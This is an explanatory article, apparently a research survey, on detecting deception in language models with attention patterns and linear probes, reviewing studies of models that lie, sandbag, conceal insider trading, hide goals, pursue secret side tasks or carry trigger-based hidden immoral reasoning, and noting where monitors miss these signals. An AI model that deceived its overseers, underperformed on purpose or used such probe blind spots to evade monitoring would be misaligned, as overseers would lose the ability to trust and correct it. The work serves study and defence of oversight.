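# Detecting deception and other hidden behaviour from attention patterns in language models

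## What does an attention pattern record, and what does a linear probe read?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. These models sometimes assert things that they contradict when asked neutrally. The text alone may not expose this, so researchers also look for signs of deception in the numbers a model computes while it writes. Most use linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the vectors of numbers inside the network) to predict a property such as "this answer is deceptive". Attention patterns instead record which earlier pieces of text the model drew on for each new piece, and in what proportion.

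Some deception might be detectable from attention patterns but not with a linear probe. Experiments can test this, but the question is easy to pose badly because the literature uses "attention" for the attention weights, for the vectors that attention heads produce, and for a type of classifier that does not use the model's attention.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward layer, which processes each token's vector on its own. "Layer 20" usually means the twentieth block. After the last block,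 the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

In latent reasoning, a model does part of its work by feeding a hidden vector back in as its next input without first converting it to words. Each such vector is called a latent thought, and later tokens can attend to it much as they would to a word.

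Each block adds its output to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a probe at a later layer may still find it.

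### One attention head

Each attention layer has several heads, eight in the original 2017 transformer and often 32 or more now. A head copies weighted information from earlier tokens to the current one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". A left-to-right model processes "it" before the later word, "tired" or "wide", that would show which noun "it" refers to. In their illustration, "it" attends strongly to both "chicken" and "road".

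To get its weights, the head multiplies the residual-stream vector of each token by three learned matrices. The results are a query (what the current token is looking for), a key (what a token offers for matching) and a value (what the head will copy if it attends there). The head then compares the query of the current token i with the key of every token j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

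Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that they cause numerical trouble in the next step. That step is the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m)), with m running over the tokens up to i

Finally the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions: outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. If Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices, the whole computation fits on one line:

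head output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

One more matrix brings this result back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds it in.

The softmax part of the formula is the attention pattern, a table with one row and one column per token. Each row shows how one token divides its attention. A model produces one table for every head in every layer. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, counted 720 per pass in a code model with 3 billion parameters and 1,920 in one with 15 billion. They note as a practical advantage that tables for inputs of a given length have the same dimensions in every model, whereas activation vectors generally differ in size between models.

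Multiplying the attention pattern by V gives the head's output. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. So either the pattern or the output can change without the other changing.

An attention weight applies to a position in the text. After the first layer, the vector at that position also contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on "chicken" usually, but not always, reflects attention to the word itself. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. The mixing was strong, although the original token usually remained the largest single contributor.

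### Two patterns, one output

An attention pattern can record which token a head attended to most, even when the head's output does not. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, A, B and C, with value vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the first run, their attention scores are 2, 0 and 0. In the second run, A and B swap scores, which changes the pattern but not the output, because A and B have the same value vector.

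| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Head output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First run | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | (0.89, 0.11) |
| Second run | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | (0.89, 0.11) |

(The weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The head reads mostly from A in one run and mostly from B in the other, but it writes exactly the same vector, so neither a linear probe nor any other classifier on that output can tell the runs apart. For example, A and B could be two places in a prompt that give the same date, one in a reliable document and the other in a message from a user who wants the date confirmed. The output would carry the date, but only the attention pattern would show whether the head got it mostly from the document or from the user's message.

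The example relies on A and B having identical values, but in long texts no such coincidence is needed. Brunner and colleagues proved that when the number of tokens n exceeds the length of the value vectors dᵥ by more than one, infinitely many sets of weights generally give the same head output. This is because n vectors in a space of only dᵥ dimensions must be linearly dependent, so one can shift weight among them without changing the weighted sum. There are at least n − dᵥ − 1 independent directions for such shifts, which is 447 for 512 tokens and value vectors of length 64. There is less room to shift weight when a head puts nearly all of it on one token, because weights cannot be negative.

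In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) found a gap in this argument. An alternative pattern counts only if the head could produce it, and a head computes its table of scores from queries and keys of limited length, which restricts the tables it can produce. With this restriction, attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had thought, though still not reliably unique. The three-token swap still counts, because scores of 0, 2, 0 are no harder to produce than 2, 0, 0.

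Brunner and colleagues also proposed a correction, "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the pattern that has no effect on the output. In the example, both runs have the same effective weights, about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.11. In BERT, heads in the middle layers seemed to attend heavily to the token that separates sentences, but the correction removed this peak because that attention had no effect on the output. Effective weights can be negative, so they can't be interpreted as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights still form a probability distribution.

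An attention pattern can contain information that the head's output lacks, and this information may help detect deception. But it did not affect the head's output, so it cannot have influenced the answer through that head. It could be a symptom of deception without being a cause, which is one reason to separate detection from the question of when a pattern explains behaviour. Cleaning up a pattern to explain behaviour may also remove information that would be useful for detection.

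### What a linear probe reads

A linear probe takes an activation vector x, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds the results:

p = σ(w · x + b)

The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels and adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes this way to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They took activations from a layer in the middle of the model and flagged a request when the score passed a threshold. Probes are appealing because they add almost no computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

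A linear probe takes one vector, but a text has many tokens, so researchers must choose how to combine the tokens' activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried the mean over tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and a softmax-weighted sum. The choice matters because a single token's activation contains information from earlier tokens only in compressed and filtered form (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026). Pooling over the sequence can recover a signal that no single position retains.

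A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations it reads and that a weighted sum can extract it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on such auxiliary classifiers warns that this does not show that the model uses the information. Failure shows even less. In the three-token example, the probe failed because it was given only the head output, but the information was still in the activations in some form. The head computes its pattern from the residual stream, so if two runs have different patterns, their residual streams already differed somewhere before the head ran.

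If the two runs differ in the current token's query, the difference is in that token's residual stream and remains there after the head adds its output, so a linear probe on the stream might well find it. If the keys of A and B differ instead, the difference is at A and B, and a probe on the current token will miss it unless some other head has copied it to that token.

A linear probe can fail even with access to all the right tokens, because an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and a weighted sum cannot multiply one part of its input by another. Suppose the query q and the key k are single numbers, each either +1 or −1. The score is high when they match and low when they don't, so the attention weight shows whether they match. But no choice of w₁, w₂ and b makes w₁q + w₂k + b positive for both matches and negative for both mismatches. A probe with one extra non-linear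 layer could learn to detect the match. A linear probe could also detect it at a later layer, if that layer writes the match into the residual stream as a separate direction.

If a linear probe misses a property, that means only that the property was not linearly readable at the layer and token examined. A fair comparison with attention patterns therefore depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched with probes, including at other layers and positions.

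### Attention probes do not read attention patterns

The attention probe has an unfortunate name. It is a classifier that learns its own weights for pooling activations over tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure: a trained query vector scores each token, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear classifier reads the weighted average. Tyagi and Heimersheim write the score as

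softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀ Aθ_v

where A is the matrix of activations, one row per token, and θ_q and θ_v are the two vectors that training adjusts. The formula resembles the one for an attention head, but the query belongs to the probe and has nothing to do with the model's own heads. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes another difference in its own write-up of the method. The probe has one weight per token, where a real head has one for every pair of tokens. If the trained query is zero, all weights are equal and the probe reduces to an ordinary linear probe on the mean.

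| Quantity | Size for a text of n tokens | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention pattern | an n × n table per head | the model's queries and keys |
| Head output | one vector per token and head | the pattern applied to the model's values |
| Residual stream | one vector per token and layer | the token's first vector plus all layer outputs so far |
| Weights of an attention probe | one number per token | a query that researchers trained afterwards |

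A good result for an attention probe is therefore evidence about the model's activations, not direct evidence of where the model attended. Results for these probes are also mixed. EleutherAI found them mostly comparable to whichever simple pooling method suited the dataset, though eight-headed probes often beat mean pooling. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a single-headed attention probe did consistently worse than a matched linear probe on mean activations. The suggested reason is that the attention probe must also learn which tokens matter, which is hard when positive examples are rare. Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and got better results by using the highest-scoring token instead of a softmax average.

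Some classifiers take attention patterns as input. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery* treats each pattern as a greyscale image and trains an image model on it. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) saves the attention maps of a model that handles images and text, averages them over heads, and fits a logistic regression for each layer. Logistic regression is also a linear classifier, so whether a method uses patterns or activations matters more than whether its classifier is linear.

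### Scoring a detector and summarising a pattern

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector scores two deceptive answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks the deceptive answer higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

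AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but somewhat misleading about how well a detector would work in use. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of positive cases the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negative cases. Even that rate can be too high for monitoring, because if one answer in a thousand is deceptive, it produces about ten false alarms for each deceptive answer.

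Whole attention patterns are unwieldy, so many studies boil each row down to its attention entropy, a measure of how widely the head spreads its attention:

H(i) = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

Entropy is zero when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, log n, when n tokens get equal weight. Longer texts allow higher values, so comparisons need some correction for length. EleutherAI, for example, compares the entropy of its probes' weights with that of a uniform spread. In the three-token example, the entropy is about 0.67 out of a possible 1.10 in both runs, using natural logarithms. Swapping A and B doesn't change it, because entropy doesn't depend on which token gets which weight. Finding no difference in entropy therefore doesn't rule out a difference in which tokens the head attends to.

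Attention sinks complicate such statistics further. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives much of the attention but contributes little information. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. The separator token in BERT seems to have served this purpose. Katzy and colleagues rescaled their patterns logarithmically because a few tokens took most of the weight in each head, and without rescaling their image model failed to learn the rest of the pattern.

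### Testing cause

Attention patterns and probes only give correlations. To find out whether a component matters, researchers change it and see how the model's answer changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a head's output to zero. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, such as an honest one and a deceptive one, and copies an activation from one run into the other. If the answer flips, the difference in that activation was enough to change it. Researchers can also block attention between chosen tokens by setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that weight zero and scales up the other weights so they still sum to one.

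These tests can give different results, as in the three-token example. Patching the head output from the first run into the second changes nothing, since the two outputs are identical. Ablating the head removes the same vector in both. But blocking attention to A leaves the first run with equal scores for B and C, so its output becomes (0.5, 0.5), while the second run's output hardly moves, to about (0.88, 0.12). Blocking shows that the first run depended on A, and patching shows that this dependence made no difference to what the head wrote. Both results are correct, so a claim that "attention to A matters" should come with the test that supports it.

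### Lies, misleading truths and honest errors

A probe, like a classifier trained on attention patterns, learns whatever separates its two sets of labelled examples, so its results depend on what the labellers counted as deception.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Under this definition, a lie can happen to be true, and someone who sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has made an honest error rather than lied. The entry also describes Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with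 him the night before. Her answer is what philosophers call a palter, a true statement meant to mislead, and it is not a lie because she believes what she says.

Applying this to a language model requires a stand-in for belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to mislead. The test first gives the model a reason to state something false, in a setting such as a press statement or a grant proposal. It then asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adds two indirect yes-or-no questions, and records "no belief" if the answers conflict. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. The benchmark does not check for intent, relying instead on scenarios in which the false statement would plausibly mislead someone, and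 it leaves out deception by omission. None of the early-2025 models it reports on was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, and models trained with more computation were more accurate but no more honest.

That last result is a good reason not to train a deception detector on true and false statements alone. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) says that people often conflate lying with hallucination, where a model is simply mistaken. Tyagi and Heimersheim guard against this by keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly under neutral conditions, so their probe cannot succeed by detecting that the model doesn't know the answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model can knowingly state a falsehood without trying to mislead anyone, for instance when an experimenter forces the words into its output.

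*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception more broadly, as a model's deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. That covers Mary's answer, which MASK would not count as a lie. A detector's name does not reliably show which definition it follows. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception. It found that they differed mainly in their training data, and that developers often described a probe as detecting deception when they had in effect trained it to detect lies.

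Other probes learn to tell an instruction to deceive from an instruction to be honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on inserted responses that stated no answer and so contained no lie. The probes still separated the two instructions. A high AUROC on that task can therefore come from recognising the instruction rather than from detecting a lie.

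## Which signals do linear probes for deception miss?

Training a probe by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive is risky, but it produced the best-known result for deception probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

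The researchers tried two training sets. One contains responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The other uses instruction pairs, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. Each pair presents the same factual statement as the model's response, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement themselves and train a logistic regression on the residual stream to predict which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

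The tests were much more realistic than this training data. In some the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes' performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

The reported catch rate was probably also too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a replication from the UK AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. With the code corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROCs, but a monitor limited to that false positive rate would miss about a quarter of deceptive responses.

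### Lies of a different kind from the training data

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four of the same datasets with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-playing and tested it on the other three. The probe scored 0.874 when the model, acting as a trader, had to confirm that it had not used insider information, and 0.706 when the model had to decide whether to report using it. The probe scored only 0.606 on sandbagging, where the model follows an instruction to do badly on some tasks.

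A 2026 replication on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters got worse results. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset, but 0.468 over 30 transfers to another dataset, which is slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored only 0.157 to 0.273, meaning they usually rated deceptive responses as less deceptive than honest ones. The responses came from the 70B model, so the small models' own deception might look different. The lowest score, 0.157, was for Llama-3.1-8B, the same model on which Yoo and Skapars got 0.606. Yoo and Skapars read activations from about halfway up the model, while the replication read them from about a quarter of the way up, which may explain part of the gap.

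To test whether the information was missing from the activations or the probe had learned the wrong thing, Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing activations vary most. Probes trained on each target dataset within this reduced space scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information.

They then searched for the components that transferred best. A probe trained only on role-playing, but restricted to 8 to 15 of these components, performed nearly as well as the probes trained on the targets. The search used labelled examples from the targets, so it couldn't be used on an unknown kind of lie, but it does show where the original probe went wrong. Some of the components that the original probe weighted most heavily separated an explicit "No" from an admission, a surface cue that works in role-playing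 dialogues and may not work elsewhere.

Natarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B, another open model. A probe trained on the standard instruction pair averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets and scored 0.374 on the MASK questions that pressure a model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

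The benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects several kinds of lies to test this sort of transfer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran probes on four of its subsets with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They supplemented training data in the benchmark's style with examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

| What the model lies about | AUROC, 20% of the way up | AUROC, 66% of the way up | Trained within the subset, 66% |
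| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column is an optimistic upper bound. It also comes from a different position, the end of a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

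An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe separates lies from honest answers but usually ranks them backwards. Moustafa and colleagues note that Liars' Bench reports 0.12 on this subset for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that denies knowing how to do something hazardous may resemble a cautious, honest assistant more than it resembles a liar in the training data. Reversing the scores would give 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled lies of this kind. The best layer also varied between subsets, so no single layer suited all four.

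### Statements that mislead without being false

A truth probe learns to separate true statements from false ones, so there is no obvious reason it would flag Mary's true but misleading answer about Valentino's mononucleosis. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, measured how much this matters using 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that was misleading but not false. When the question is what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the misleading answer describes what most African predators hunt.

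Berger's probes use attention head outputs, not attention patterns or the residual stream. For each head, Berger trained a logistic regression on the head's output at the last token of true and false statements, then combined the ten most accurate heads in a final classifier. Berger trained one version on statements alone and another on short dialogues in which each statement answered a question. The table gives the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged.

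| Model and training data | Lies | Misleading, not false | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B, statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

When trained on statements alone, all three probes caught significantly fewer misleading answers than lies. Training on dialogues narrowed the gap in every model and reduced false alarms, even though the dialogues contained no extra examples of misleading truths. Perhaps a false answer to a question looks more like an attempt to mislead than a false sentence does on its own. The Mistral figures are less reliable because its probes classified only 61–66% of ordinary true and false statements correctly.

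In this test Berger fed the answers to the models, so the probes had to recognise misleading text already in the input. Berger separately tested whether the models would choose such answers. After two examples, Gemma picked the misleading option for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama for 67, but Mistral did so for only 22.

### Recognising deception and producing it

A model may represent deception differently when reading a deceptive answer than when writing one. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, looked for a direction in activation space that is active in both cases. They asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B to judge whether finished responses were deceptive, and trained probes on the residual stream just before the models gave their verdict. When the models saw only the final answer and its defence, the probes reached AUCs between 0.92 and 0.96.

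They then applied the same directions to activations from the models' own writing, comparing a deceptive response with a non-deceptive one for each scenario. The deceptive response scored higher in 66–69% of pairs, but random directions in the same space did about as well, and the top 5% of them exceeded 73% in Qwen and 82% in GPT-OSS.

This doesn't establish that the direction is inactive during writing. Asad and colleagues averaged the activations over each response, and a few large components dominated the averages. The largest tracked response length. Almost any direction picks up some of this effect, so it is hard for the direction to outperform random ones. They say that a decisive test would first rescale the activations to remove the effect. For now, their result is a reason not to assume that a probe that recognises deceptive text will also detect when a model is deceiving.

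### Latent thoughts: the signal fades with position

Where a probe is placed matters even more when a model reasons in latent thoughts, because there is no written reasoning to check. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) built a small model that gives acceptable answers after immoral latent reasoning, then tried to detect that reasoning with linear probes.

The training data, MoralChain, consists of 12,000 social scenarios based on Moral Stories, an earlier dataset. Each scenario has a situation, an intention, a social norm, and a moral and an immoral action. GPT-4o wrote two five-step lines of reasoning for each scenario, one moral and one immoral. The moral one considers the norm and ends with the moral action. The immoral one considers deception and harmful options, but may end with either action.

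Ramjee trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using a curriculum based on Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent thoughts. Two artificial tokens served as triggers. The arming trigger accompanied immoral reasoning, and the release trigger let that reasoning affect the answer.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Share of training data | Moral answers in the test |
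| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Moral | Moral | 40% | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

Ramjee counts a state as armed if adding the release trigger makes the model give an immoral answer, so the test doesn't require interpreting the latent thoughts. With the arming trigger alone, the answers look nearly the same as normal ones, so a monitor that reads only the answers would have little evidence that the model is armed.

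The model used six latent thoughts in the tests, and Ramjee trained a separate logistic regression on each. Ramjee trained the regressions to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, which lead to different answers. The test was to distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither trigger, which lead to nearly identical answers.

| Latent thought | AUROC on the training contrast | AUROC on the test contrast | Test accuracy |
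| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.951 | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.922 | 84.7% |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.874 | 78.3% |
| 4 | 0.978 | 0.803 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.724 | 64.8% |
| 6 | 0.943 | 0.651 | 58.3% |

A probe on the first latent thought detects most armed cases, but a probe on the sixth does little better than guessing. The probe on the sixth still scores 0.943 on the training contrast, presumably because that thought already reflects the coming answer, which differs in the training contrast but not in the test. In Ramjee's plots of example trajectories, the armed ones began near those that end in immoral answers and then moved towards the normal ones, a pattern Ramjee calls "plan then suppress".

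A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detects traces of the arming trigger token, which appears on only one side of each contrast. Those traces might well be strongest in the first latent thought and fade afterwards. Ramjee excluded the release trigger as a cue but not the arming trigger. One way to check would be to train a second arming trigger with the same kind of reasoning and see whether the probe transfers to it.

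A signal that is easy to read at one position can be nearly gone five steps later. Ramjee did not analyse attention, so it is unknown whether the model's answer draws on the early latent thoughts directly or only on what remains in the last one. The model is also tiny and the behaviour is artificial. Ramjee leaves open whether the signal would fade in the same way in larger models, or in models that become misaligned without such training.

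### Labelled lies that may not be lies

Some apparent failures may come from the test data. To study lies that nobody requests in the prompt, researchers use "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a fault. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or may repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said.

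Asad and colleagues found a similar problem in models from Liars' Bench that answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be correct, on average. If those ratings reflect what the models believe, the false answers are not lies, and a lie detector is right not to flag them.

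Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms and used their written reasoning to check what they believed. One type believes that the user is female. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. On these models, a probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and a classifier based on output probabilities scored 0.52 and 0.50 in balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers. A new probe, trained on responses to the question of whether the model had lied, scored 0.65. All three had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies.

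The older probes still performed poorly with better labels. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

### Richer probes and more training data

The best reply in defence of probes is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. Two kinds, one linear and one with a small non-linear network, combined separate probes for each layer and used only the final token. The other two used many tokens and layers together.

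One of these is the "axial" probe, a more elaborate kind of attention probe. It is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. The other, EFC, uses averages and covariances of the activations instead of attention.

In SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent secretly works on a side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. On most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes both scored 0.98 and the linear probes scored 0.89. Since EFC matched the axial probe without using attention, the gain probably came from reading more tokens and layers rather than from attention itself.

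Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether axial probes could tell a false denial of a hidden goal from a true one. They used seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained and added one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms in mathematics. That last score rose to 0.93 when the context contained an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have been aware of its goal before. Much of the missed signal was evidently in the activations.

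However, a much simpler method did about as well as the axial probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. They set out to detect only statements that a model believes to be false, so these probes are not meant to catch true but misleading statements.

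Other attempts to fix the training data had smaller effects. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of factual statements. With pairs written for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, mean AUROC over the ten datasets rose from 0.689 to 0.797, but the second figure is optimistic because it uses whichever pair did best on each dataset. Yoo and Skapars had a language model pick the components that looked most relevant to deception in general, without seeing the target data. This raised AUROC on reporting insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881, 78% of the way to the best score their search had found. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, 25% of the way.

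More expressive probes and more varied training data don't reliably improve detection. In the study by Moustafa and colleagues, a probe that could multiply pairs of features averaged 0.42 over the four Liars' Bench subsets, while plain logistic regression averaged 0.47. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had just lied, instead of training probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, and combining more datasets did not help. The labels were also unreliable, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

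These findings are hard to reconcile with the success of Hollinsworth and colleagues. The amount of data may partly explain the difference. Hopkins and colleagues trained on about 5,000 examples at a time, and Moustafa and colleagues drew only 1,000 from DolusChat, while Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance in SHADE-Arena kept improving up to about 153,000 examples. They drew on all 28 sources at every size, so this improvement came from more data rather than more varied data.

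### Which failures might attention help with?

The transfer failures give little reason to use attention patterns instead. Probes trained on the target data usually succeed, so the activations contain the signal. A classifier trained on attention patterns from the same role-playing dialogues could rely on an explicit "No" just as easily, and it would also be trained on any wrong labels.

Failures by probes trained on the right data would be more interesting, but they are rare and hard to interpret. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe for Gemma-2-27B on only the hazardous multiple-choice questions, and it scored just 0.61 on them. A linear probe may be unable to detect the signal at that layer and position. But Cooney and colleagues report label noise in this part of Liars' Bench, which would limit any detector's score.

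Misleading truths are a better candidate for detection from attention patterns. Whether a true statement misleads depends on how it relates to the question and on what the speaker leaves out. An attention pattern might show that a model drew on a relevant fact in its context but did not mention it. Berger's results suggest trying dialogue training first, though, because it closed much of the gap without any new signal.

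Linear probes seem most likely to miss a signal when it exists at one position and the probe reads another. A probe on Ramjee's sixth latent thought cannot show whether the answer draws on the first thought, whereas an attention pattern directly links the answer to that thought. However, a monitor could easily probe the first thought as well instead of reading attention. Likewise, the probes that Asad and colleagues tested were trained on models judging text, and a probe trained on activations from deceptive writing might succeed where those did not.

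## How does attention change when a model is told to lie?

A lie told on request is the simplest case for tracing how information moves between token positions, because researchers know which tokens contain the instruction to lie and which contain the question. *Can LLMs Lie?*, by Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, traces such lies through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. A typical prompt includes an instruction to answer in one word, followed by "Tell a lie or deceive the user. What is the capital of Australia?"

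In chat models, a template adds a few formatting tokens between the question and the answer to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. These template tokens are the same for every question, but Huan and colleagues found that the model depends on them to lie.

### The lie takes shape before the answer begins

They first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra", the true answer, with high confidence. Two tokens later, in the middle of the template, their predictions varied among New York, Sydney and Perth. At the last token before the answer, the prediction settled on "Melbourne". None of the earlier predictions appeared in the output, because at each template position the final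 layer switched to the next formatting token.

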